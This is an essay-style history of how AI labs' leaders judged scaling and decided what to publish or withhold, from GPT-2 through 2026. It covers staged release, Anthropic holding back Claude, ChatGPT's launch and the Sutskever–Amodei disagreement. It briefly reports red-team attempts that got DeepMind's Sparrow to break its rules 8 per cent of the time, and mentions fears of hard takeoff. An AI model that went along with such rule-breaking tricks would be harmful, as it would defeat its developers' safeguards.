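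OpenAI answered part of this criticism by sharing the model with four research organisations and publishing a large set of GPT-2's outputs, so that others could work on detecting such text. That helped researchers whom OpenAI chose or who needed only the text, but not a student who wanted to examine the full model. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that OpenAI belonged to, still considered staged release "a useful experiment", because it had made researchers discuss when and how to publish risky work.

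Clark now suspects that the slow release led to more copies of GPT-2, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That may be true of some of them, but OpenAI reported in August 2019 that two of the groups working on similar models, Hugging Face and a team in Seattle, had adopted staged release themselves. Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train, doubled it to be safe, and compared the result with $500 for 2024, also a doubled estimate. Training had become 200 times cheaper in five years, and nobody can keep control of such a technology for long. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the new cost even lower, at around $20.

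### Was GPT-2 anything new?

Lipton's main complaint was that GPT-2 was ordinary. In 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and Google had already built large language models and adapted them to many tasks. He called OpenAI's results "interesting but not surprising" and said any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have produced such work within a month or two. On Twitter he called the research "perfectly ordinary", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*.

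He was right about the method and nearly right about the timing. The Seattle team presented its own GPT-2-style model in May, and by August Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who also found the "too dangerous" headline overwrought, was more impressed by the output. She compared an earlier text program to a dripping tap and GPT-2 to Niagara Falls.

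Sutskever and Amodei could have accepted Lipton's description and drawn the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had made GPT-2 mainly by enlarging GPT-1, which had less than a tenth as many parameters and less than a tenth as much data, so it could do the same again without waiting for a new idea. Clark recalled that he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2 and saw "all the successors to it" that they could build by scaling.

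The announcement mentioned this idea only in a sentence below a table of test scores, where OpenAI wrote that it expected performance to rise with more compute and data. OpenAI, journalists and critics all gave far more space to fake news. As a result, the loudest public argument about language models before ChatGPT was mostly about what people might do with GPT-2, and hardly touched on how good GPT-4 might be.

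### GPT-3 without a press campaign

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper fifteen months later without a blog post or media campaign. Gwern Branwen wrote that there was little public discussion beyond "the snidely dismissive". Enthusiasm came in the summer, when developers with access began to post what the model could do. On 19 July 2020 Altman wrote on Twitter that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". He called the model impressive but said it had serious weaknesses and made silly mistakes. He also wrote that AI would change the world and that GPT-3 was only an early glimpse.

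Others were harsher. In August, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published an article that called GPT-3 a "bloviator" with no idea what it was talking about. In one of their tests, they gave it a story in which somebody pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation said that the drinker was dead. In October, Yann LeCun compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. He argued that an aeroplane might break altitude records, but that reaching the moon requires a different kind of machine.

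Marcus and Davis had found a real weakness, similar to one Brown and colleagues had reported themselves, but we can infer little from it about later models. LeCun's comparison does apply to later models, but in making it he assumed what he needed to prove, that the method cannot produce general intelligence.

Altman was responding to too much enthusiasm, so his comment is a poor example of an insider retreating from mockery. He had an interest in lowering expectations of a product that OpenAI had just begun to sell, and he described its weaknesses accurately.

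### Did mockery make anyone say less?

The best evidence that criticism changed OpenAI's behaviour is in the magazine article Hao published a year after the GPT-2 announcement. She quoted an internal strategy document in which the company planned to change its tone so that it would antagonise machine learning researchers only when it meant to. OpenAI wanted their support because it hoped to influence governments. A commenter in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)* had made a similar point. The commenter agreed with the decision to withhold GPT-2 but thought that provoking such a strong negative reaction was a bad way to become a trusted authority on AI safety.

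The quiet publication of GPT-3 fits that plan, but it also has other explanations. OpenAI was preparing to sell access to its models, and announced this two weeks later with plenty of publicity. The company never released GPT-3 for download, so the complaints about secrecy did not make it more open.

Ridicule does not seem to have quietened OpenAI. On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after GPT-2, when the criticism was still fresh, Sutskever signed the announcement that the company needed billions of dollars to build AGI. He sounded less urgent about AGI on a podcast that April than he had at a conference the previous November, which could also suggest a retreat, but he signed the announcement between those two appearances.

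Individuals kept talking too. Legg kept repeating his AGI forecast despite the eye-rolling. OpenAI employees defended the GPT-2 decision against Anandkumar and other critics in TWIML's live panel discussion *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), and the company testified to Congress about synthetic media that June. Researchers mocked Sutskever's "slightly conscious" post in February 2022. Only three months later, Nando de Freitas declared that the game was over, and Sutskever discussed superintelligence at length with Spencer Greenberg later that year.

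Clark remembers a hostile reaction to GPT-2, with people seeing the release as "weird marketing for a trinket", a betrayal of academic openness, or the work of young people who didn't understand the world. He says he learned to support strong claims with experiments and to expect a backlash when he departed from a field's customs. He doesn't say that the hostility made him keep quiet, and he later gave evidence to Congress and attended international summits on AI safety.

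This record over-represents people who spoke, because someone whom ridicule silenced in 2016 would have left no lecture or post to find. Junior researchers had more to lose than Sutskever or Altman because they depended on the good opinion of reviewers and future employers. Yet since ChatGPT, anyone who had privately believed in scaling could gain credit by saying so, and Altman, who has described the mockery most vividly, says people spoke up anyway.

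Ridicule more plausibly affected the listeners than the laboratories. A researcher who had watched OpenAI warn about GPT-2, and then seen no strong evidence of misuse, had a reason to discount the company's later claims. The indifference to GPT-3 that Branwen described is consistent with this, although the researchers he had in mind may simply have found GPT-3's test scores unimpressive.

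## Did the laboratories keep quiet to avoid starting a race?

Anthropic did for some months in 2022. It had a working version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not release it, partly because its leaders feared starting a race. This is the clearest case before ChatGPT. AI companies published the main results on scaling while their insiders were forming their beliefs, and when the companies withheld something, they usually had other reasons as well.

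### How a demonstration can start a race

Race acceleration is the effect in which showing or releasing a capability makes rivals invest more and move faster. For example, a company might be deciding whether to spend $100 million on a large language model that would earn $300 million if it worked. If the managers think it has a 20 per cent chance of working, they can expect to earn $60 million on average, so they don't build it. Then a rival demonstrates such a model. The managers now know it can be done, though not how, and raise their estimate to 80 per cent. They can now expect $240 million, so they go ahead, and investors who make the same calculation lend them the money. People who worry about race acceleration think safety suffers because each company has less time to test a model before another overtakes it.

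ChatGPT did start a race. OpenAI published no paper on it, but it gained a million users in five days. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* reported early in 2023 that Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, that Alphabet's investors were waiting for Google's answer, and that Baidu reportedly planned to add a chatbot to its search engine in March. Google declared a "code red" and hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*.

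GPT-3 had much less effect, although OpenAI disclosed far more about it. Five months after the paper, Gwern Branwen could find no published rival of similar size. Managers who read the paper may have accepted that the method worked but doubted that anyone would pay for the result. In the example above, they would have doubted the $300 million. ChatGPT removed that doubt by showing that millions of people wanted to use a language model. Releasing a popular product was therefore more likely to start a race than publishing a paper.

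Fear of a rival had also helped create OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The following February, Musk told Greg Brockman that DeepMind was making obvious progress and causing him "extreme mental stress", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That week he also urged OpenAI's leaders to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people around the world would notice. A new laboratory needs results that impress the researchers it wants to hire, and those results will impress its rivals too.

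### "It will make sense to start being less open"

OpenAI's leaders discussed secrecy within a month of announcing the company. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe, and cited "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

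Sutskever summarised the essay's concern as a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so quickly that people have no time to react. He argued that if this can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware skip the research and build an unsafe one. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. He took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

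Sutskever worried that one reckless developer could use published methods, which is related to the fear of a race but distinct from it. A race can start even among well-meaning developers, after a demonstration that reveals no method. Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to become less open only as it got closer to building AI, so his email doesn't explain any silence in 2016.

OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit, to show that he had never expected the company to give AGI away. In the body of that reply, the quotation stops just before the remark about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted the remark the same week and concluded that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". An email that Brockman sent Musk in November 2015 supports this reading. He wrote that OpenAI's launch message should above all appeal to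 researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire".

But "mostly" is hard to prove, and OpenAI didn't keep its reservations entirely private. In March 2016 a fact checker at Wired asked whether the company was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". This was close to what Sutskever had written in January, but it left out his points about a hard takeoff and recruitment. Two years later OpenAI said publicly in its Charter that it expected to publish less.

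### The Claude that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it mainly for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic first explained that decision on 8 March 2023, fourteen weeks after ChatGPT came out. By then it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

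Anthropic's essay implies, but does not state, that the company held Claude back to prevent a race. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrations "even without publication". It also warned that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy systems they could not trust.

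In the summer of 2022, Dario Amodei held back a newly trained Claude for fear of setting off a race, according to a 2024 TIME profile of Anthropic. He told the magazine he suspected this had been the right decision, though he didn't think the question was clear-cut. In February 2026, NDTV reported, he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic "were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said that once somebody else had released a chatbot, the race had begun and Anthropic could release its own. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

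Two of his co-founders have described a less deliberate choice. According to Summify's summary of a 2025 interview with Tom Brown, the first Claude product was a bot for the workplace chat program Slack, built in mid-2022, which Anthropic held back both because it was unsure of the effect on society and because its systems for serving users were underdeveloped. Benjamin Mann said on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025 that he had set up Anthropic's product team and had persuaded "the whole company" that it needed a product as well as research. He doesn't date that argument or mention a withheld Claude in the transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). If that argument was still going on in mid-2022, some of Mann's colleagues weren't planning to sell anything and could have left Claude unreleased without fearing a race.

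| Account | Stage that Claude had reached | Reason for not releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | First version trained in spring 2022 | Safety research came first |
| TIME's profile, 2024 | Newly trained in summer 2022 | Fear of a race |
| Brown, in Summify, 2025 | Slack bot in mid-2022 | Unsure of social impact; serving systems not ready |
| Amodei to Kamath, in NDTV, 2026 | "Early version" in 2022, before ChatGPT | Fear of an arms race; too little time for safety |

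The dates are compatible. Anthropic could have trained the first version in the spring of 2022, turned it into a Slack bot by the middle of the year and decided over the summer not to release it. It presumably kept improving the model, so the Claude it released to the public on 14 March 2023 was probably not the version it had withheld.

The reasons are compatible too, but if Anthropic couldn't have served a million users, it gave up little by waiting. Waiting was the costly sacrifice Amodei describes only if the company could have launched something like ChatGPT. The fear of a race is also more prominent in later accounts, from a time when it reflected better on Anthropic. However, Branwen has written that he discussed the company's policy with Amodei in late October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only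 "second-best" ones and let others move first. If he remembers correctly, Amodei was describing a policy against racing a month before ChatGPT.

Three to eight months passed between the training of the first Claude and the release of ChatGPT, depending on when Claude was good enough for the public. Amodei's figure of a few months gained by waiting is therefore about right if a free public Claude would have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did. If Anthropic could have served only a few thousand people, waiting gained less time.

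In October 2023, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper praising Anthropic's delay. She and her co-authors argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety believable by accepting a cost, and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off at other companies. Altman reportedly complained to her about the paper a few weeks before she and other directors voted to dismiss him.

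### Did a rumour about Claude hurry ChatGPT?

Keeping Claude private may have helped cause the release that Anthropic feared. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's staff had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, and that in November 2022 their leaders told them to launch one within weeks. The staff added a chat window to an existing OpenAI model and called the result a "low-key research preview". In his book on DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby also attributes the haste to a rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot, but he adds that the rumour was false.

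A summary of a later article, Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, partly supports this. Some employees worried that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product, but Altman went ahead, "hoping to beat a competitor to market" and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. The summary doesn't name the competitor.

Several journalists have reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a competitor, and at least two accounts identify Anthropic. These reports may rely on the same few people, and no email or memo from November 2022 has emerged that explains the release date. Some people who follow AI safety closely guessed that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and got the idea for ChatGPT from it. OpenAI hardly needed the idea, because it had been training models to follow instructions for more than a year.

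If the rumour did matter, it shows a weakness in keeping a model secret to avoid a race, which works only if rivals don't hear about the model. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI less than two years before, and many people in San Francisco had friends at both companies. A rival that hears only a rumour may think a launch is imminent and hurry more than it would if it knew the other company had decided to wait.

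### Other reasons to hold back

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 had more to do with commerce. Its technical report, published with the model on 14 March 2023, omitted the parameter count, training compute, hardware and make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge the next day that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became more powerful.

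Asked about OpenAI's earlier practice of sharing its research, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI would be extremely powerful, publishing the means to build it made no sense. Seven years earlier, he had told Musk privately that openness would be right only for a time. On that view, OpenAI had not been wrong to share its early work and was now making a change it had always intended.

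The GPT-4 report disclosed that OpenAI had accurately predicted the model's final loss from much smaller models, none trained with more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company whose main worry was a race would have kept that quiet, because it showed rivals that scaling still worked and that they could plan for it. OpenAI withheld the details a rival would need to copy GPT-4, as a company would to protect a product.

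Google held back its chatbots mainly to protect its reputation. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Human judges rated replies for being sensible and for being specific, and Meena averaged 79 per cent across the two measures, against 86 per cent for people. Google did not let the public try it, citing concerns about safety and bias. In May 2021 it demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in conversations where it played the planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. A small public trial began only in August 2022. That December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, had told staff the company had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

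Google can't have been trying to prevent a race by keeping its abilities secret, because it demonstrated LaMDA at its largest annual event. It did have good reason to fear embarrassment. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Musk cited Tay the following month as an example of how quickly AI can "turn incredibly negative". In November 2022 Meta took down Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints about the nonsense it produced. When Google hurried to announce Bard in February 2023, an advertisement for it contained a factual error about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

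DeepMind also had a chatbot, Sparrow, which it described in a paper in September 2022. It had built Sparrow from Chinchilla and trained it to follow rules such as not pretending to be human. When people tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, they succeeded 8 per cent of the time. DeepMind called it a research model and did not release it. A failure rate that high is reason enough to delay a product, whether or not the company worried about starting a race.

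Laboratories can also be cautious about unfinished products long after a race has begun. Mann said that Anthropic later built a consumer application in which Claude operates the user's computer, but could not make it safe enough to trust. The company released a version for software developers instead. By then Anthropic was competing openly with OpenAI and Google, so it can't have held the application back to prevent a race.

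### If they feared a race, why did they publish?

The people who kept Claude private had already helped write the 2020 study that showed how to predict the gains from scaling, and in 2022 they argued in print that scaling laws make large models a safer investment. According to the race argument, a laboratory should not tell its rivals or their investors such things. Anthropic even listed the scaling laws and GPT-3 among its founders' achievements in the essay where it announced its policy of not publishing such work.

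Anthropic's founders could reply that they changed their minds, or that in 2020 they worked for OpenAI and did not control what it published. In Hao's account, Amodei had wanted to delay the release of GPT-3. But he and several future colleagues co-wrote the scaling study, and Anthropic itself published the paper on investment a few months before it trained Claude.

Anthropic also made a large exception to its policy by publishing methods for making models "helpful, honest, and harmless", which it counted as safety research while admitting that they were often "economically valuable". In April 2022, around the time it was training the first Claude, it published a detailed paper on using human feedback to turn language models into chat assistants, and released a large set of the human judgements it had collected. A competitor could learn much of what it needed to build a chatbot from that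 paper, though Anthropic kept secret how good Claude itself had become.

Laboratories also had to persuade investors that large models would succeed, and those investors were free to back other companies. Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round that same April. Mann recalled doing "a bunch of demos for Microsoft to help raise a billion dollars" when he was at OpenAI, and connected the demos with GPT-3. He may be merging two events, since Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper. But if his account is right in substance, OpenAI was using demonstrations to raise money before the public had heard of GPT-3.

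The designer Andy Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's essay, that the essay never discusses anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, investors and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed an extended justification. His criticism is fair, since the delay of 2022 shows only that Anthropic could resist the pressure once, when it was small and had no customers to lose.

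The pressure is central to a dispute over whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier forward. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, presenting it as better than its rivals' models on most standard tests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had believed that the company had a policy against doing this, as had Branwen after his conversation with Amodei. Some employees replied that avoiding the frontier had once been a general strategy but never a commitment. Other people who had followed the company closely said they had never heard of such a promise before Claude 3 came out.

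No document containing the promise has appeared. In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrations, and said that it "generally" did not publish work on capabilities. Anthropic therefore probably didn't break a written commitment. But two well-informed people, one of them an investor, thought its chief executive had described a firm policy. Either they misunderstood him or he let them believe something more reassuring than he was willing to put in writing.

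### From silence to public appeals in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic no longer kept quiet about models it held back. It announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, then made it available two months later with added safeguards. Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had held hushed meetings in Washington and that its valuation had risen sharply in the meantime. The danger may still have been real, since a company may need two months to build safeguards. But withholding a model can't prevent a race if the company tells everyone how powerful the model is. In 2019, people set out to copy GPT-2 after OpenAI announced that it was holding back the full version.

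By September 2026, warnings that had mostly circulated among specialists were part of ordinary politics. That month, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. His warning reached over 100 million accounts on X, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz responded to it. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers. ChatGPT was then five months old, most people were still astonished by it, and there was no public backlash for his warning to build on.

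On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

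Amodei was still worried about a race, but he drew the opposite conclusion about speaking out. In 2022 silence had some chance of preventing a race, because most investors and the public did not yet know what language models could do. Four years later every large technology company knew, and one that slowed down alone would fall behind. The companies could slow down only by agreement, which required discussing the danger openly. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither promise limited how fast the two companies could build their next models.

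## What did the insiders themselves fail to foresee?

OpenAI's staff expected only a modest audience for ChatGPT, but it started the race that Anthropic had hoped to put off. Insiders who were right about scaling also misjudged which kinds of work AI would do first. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei now disagree about how far scaling can go.

### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT, which was free to use, a "research preview" and said it wanted to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI listed five limitations, starting with wrong answers that sound plausible, and ran a contest for useful feedback with up to $500 in credits. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance", as Heaven (2023) reported in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. His colleague John Schulman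 expected it to gain a following, but one far smaller than it got.

Some OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023). ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, more than ten times that guess. The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that UBS based its estimates on data from the analytics firm Similarweb.

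Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable, his colleague Mark Chen recalled on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025). The night before the launch, OpenAI's staff were still debating whether to release it. Sutskever later told MIT Technology Review that he had expected people to ask, "Why are you doing this? This is so boring!"

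OpenAI's leaders kept underestimating ChatGPT after its release. Nick Turley, who runs the product, said on a podcast that on the first day he wondered whether the dashboard counting users was broken, and on the third he was sure the interest would fade. The host, Andrew Mayne, who was at OpenAI then, remembers Sam Altman saying much the same thing at the Christmas party, several weeks into the boom.

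OpenAI's conduct at the time supports these recollections, though modest surprise is an appealing story for a successful company to tell. It ran out of GPUs and database connections, and ChatGPT was down so often that the team put up a page with a humorous poem about the failure. A company that expected tens of millions of users would have prepared for them. OpenAI did have some hopes for the product, since private testers had liked it, and the company reportedly wanted to beat a competitor to market.

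### How a believer in scaling could misjudge a product

A larger model was not the main reason for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, early in 2022. Jan Leike told Heaven that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year, and Schulman said that ChatGPT did not score very differently from them on standard tests. OpenAI had added conversations to the training data, put the model in a chat window and made it free.

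The launch post contains an example of what the extra training did. A user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, replies that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506, then offers to imagine the visit anyway. Most people would find the second answer more useful, but even someone who was right about the scaling curve could not have used it to predict how many people would sign up, because the formula has no term for price or ease of use.

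People who work with a model every day also get used to it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". Staff probably thought even less of GPT-3.5 after comparing it with GPT-4, which had finished training in August. Sutskever had also chosen difficult questions for his test, so a score of five out of ten was a poor guide to how the model would handle an ordinary request, such as one for a polite email to a landlord. Earlier that year he had told Spencer Greenberg that researchers notice a system's failures so much that they underestimate its successor, yet he then underestimated a model that OpenAI had already built.

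Fedus had a better reason for doubt, since many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had disappointed people. Meta had withdrawn Galactica less than two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Anyone judging by those cases would have expected ChatGPT to draw a small audience.

In 2022, OpenAI's leaders didn't foresee the coming public reaction, so they weren't hiding it. Despite also knowing a great deal about models, Amodei has since made the opposite mistake and expected the public to take notice sooner than it did. He told Patel in February 2026 that his biggest surprise of the previous three years was how little the public recognised what was about to happen.

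### The order in which AI would take on work

Altman expected machines to do creative work last. According to Fortune (2023), in 2014, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he described a future in which AI did impressive technical work and people kept the creative work. When OpenAI presented its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, he wrote that a decade earlier people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and perhaps one day creative work. "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order," he added, according to The Decoder. In October 2023 he told a conference that creativity had been easier for AI than people had thought.

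He had already changed part of this order in his March 2021 essay, which put legal work before assembly lines. The belief that more compute helps was little use for getting the order right, because where it helps first depends partly on data. The internet contains enormous numbers of pictures and stories but few records of the forces a hand applies when picking up a glass. The order also depends on how much mistakes matter. A designer can throw away nine bad pictures and keep the tenth, but a robot that drops nine glasses out of ten is useless.

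Amodei told Patel that progress since 2023 had been roughly what he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted how much of it would be in writing code. In 2025 he had forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of the lines of code within three to six months, which he said had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Amodei now calls the share of lines written by AI a very weak measure, because engineers also design systems, test them and decide what to build.

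Altman told a conference in Sydney on 26 May 2026 that he had thought many more entry-level office jobs would have disappeared by then (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*). He said he was "delighted to be wrong". Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of such jobs within five years, a deadline that is still some years away.

### What happened to the robots and the games

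OpenAI put years of work into robotics and games, areas Sutskever had stressed to Elon Musk in 2017. Its robotic hand solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019 but often dropped it. OpenAI ended its robotics research the following year and moved the team to other work. Its five-player Dota program beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, and OpenAI then retired it.

Neither project produced anything like general intelligence, but OpenAI later trained ChatGPT on human preferences with the same algorithm it had used for both the hand and the Dota players. That algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that changes a network in small steps. The early believers were right that compute mattered but often wrong about what to use it for, and they could recover because they had several projects running at once.

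### Why the winners seem to have known

Suppose that in 2017 a hundred researchers each staked their career on one of ten approaches to AI, with ten people on each, and one approach succeeded. Journalists would interview the ten winners, who could all truthfully say they had believed in it from the start. The journalists would hear the same ten stories even if the researchers had drawn lots to choose their approach. To judge whether the winners had unusual insight, they would also have to ask the other ninety how sure they had been. Few journalists interview researchers about projects that closed, such as a robotics project from 2017.

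The insiders' correct predictions were not just luck. In a recording dated February 2018, a year before GPT-2, Sutskever said that larger language models would go surprisingly far. The insiders also raised the money and ran the experiments, so they helped to bring about the result they had predicted. But interviewers return to the remarks that came true, which makes the insiders seem to have known more than they did.

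Small errors of memory also make the story of the early believers neater and more heroic. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that Sutskever once drove from Toronto to New York and filled the boot of a car with graphics chips for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. Sutskever insists that he bought them online. The same article dates OpenAI's first GPT model to 2016, two years too early.

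An early hunch can be remembered later as a forecast. Amodei remembers thinking in 2019 that the chance of success was about 50 per cent. If the models had then stopped improving, nobody would now call that belief foresight, even though he would have had the same evidence for it. His admission is valuable because most people who tell such stories leave out the probability.

### Where Sutskever and Amodei now disagree

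Sutskever's view of scaling has changed since he left OpenAI. Patel interviewed him while he was still there and titled one chapter of the interview "New ideas are overrated". In a second interview, on 25 November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research was beginning. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do.

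Under the 2020 scaling law, a hundred times the compute would cut the loss by about a fifth. Sutskever doubted what this improvement would bring in practice, though he did not predict that it would stop. He said models did very well on tests but disappointed people in practical use because they generalised poorly from their training to new situations. He suggested developers might be partly to blame, for example by training models too narrowly with reinforcement learning.

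He also thought that reinforcement learning yields little learning for the compute it uses. A model learning to predict text gets a correction for every token, but a model learning from reward may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. This inefficiency matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute. If it takes 1 per cent, using ten times as much adds only 9 per cent to the total. If it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by five and a half. Sutskever believed that some companies already spent more compute on reinforcement learning than on text prediction, though his source was posts on Twitter.

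Three months later, Amodei told Patel that he still believed the hypothesis in his old "Big Blob of Compute" memo, and that it applied to reinforcement learning too. Companies had found that scores in mathematics contests rose by about the same amount each time they multiplied training time by a given factor. He said Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks. Patel noted that no one had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the one for text, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

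Amodei expects better generalisation because broader training text gave GPT-2 abilities that GPT-1 lacked. For example, GPT-2 could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. He thinks the same change is happening in reinforcement learning, as developers extend training from mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

Patel objected that a system that could learn as people do would not need special training to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. Amodei answered that developers wanted models to generalise and did not intend to teach every skill separately. He accepted that models need far more text than any person reads, but compared their training partly to evolution, which gives people a brain already prepared to learn. The comparison may explain why training needs so much text, but it doesn't show that the trained model will learn a new job as well as a person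 does. Amodei was least sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Sutskever had said before ChatGPT that just enlarging GPT-3 would leave gaps, and Amodei wrote in his memo that progress required a suitable objective as well as compute. A much better way to reward a model would count as research for Sutskever and as the fifth item on Amodei's list. Each also has a company to finance. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion, too little to outspend the largest laboratories, so it needs ideas to matter. Anthropic has to persuade investors to pay for ever more compute. Amodei has told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*.

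Test results since November 2025 support Amodei's view of the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, reported in September 2026 that the best score on it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to Sutskever's complaint, because it consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent that September. With software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

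That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models barely generalise. But it doesn't show that scale produced the gain, since companies change their methods and compute together. The better software alone added 37 points. A direct test of Sutskever's claim would need a model trained with a hundred times more compute and no new techniques.

The best recent evidence for Sutskever comes from work that is less like a test. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they had given Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The model did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of its results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and the study predates Astra. In August, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40 per cent of large companies were expanding their use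 of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before, while the share of firms reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37 per cent. Poor generalisation could explain why that share did not rise, but so could the legal checks, security permissions and staff training that, according to Amodei, slow down large companies even when the model is good enough.
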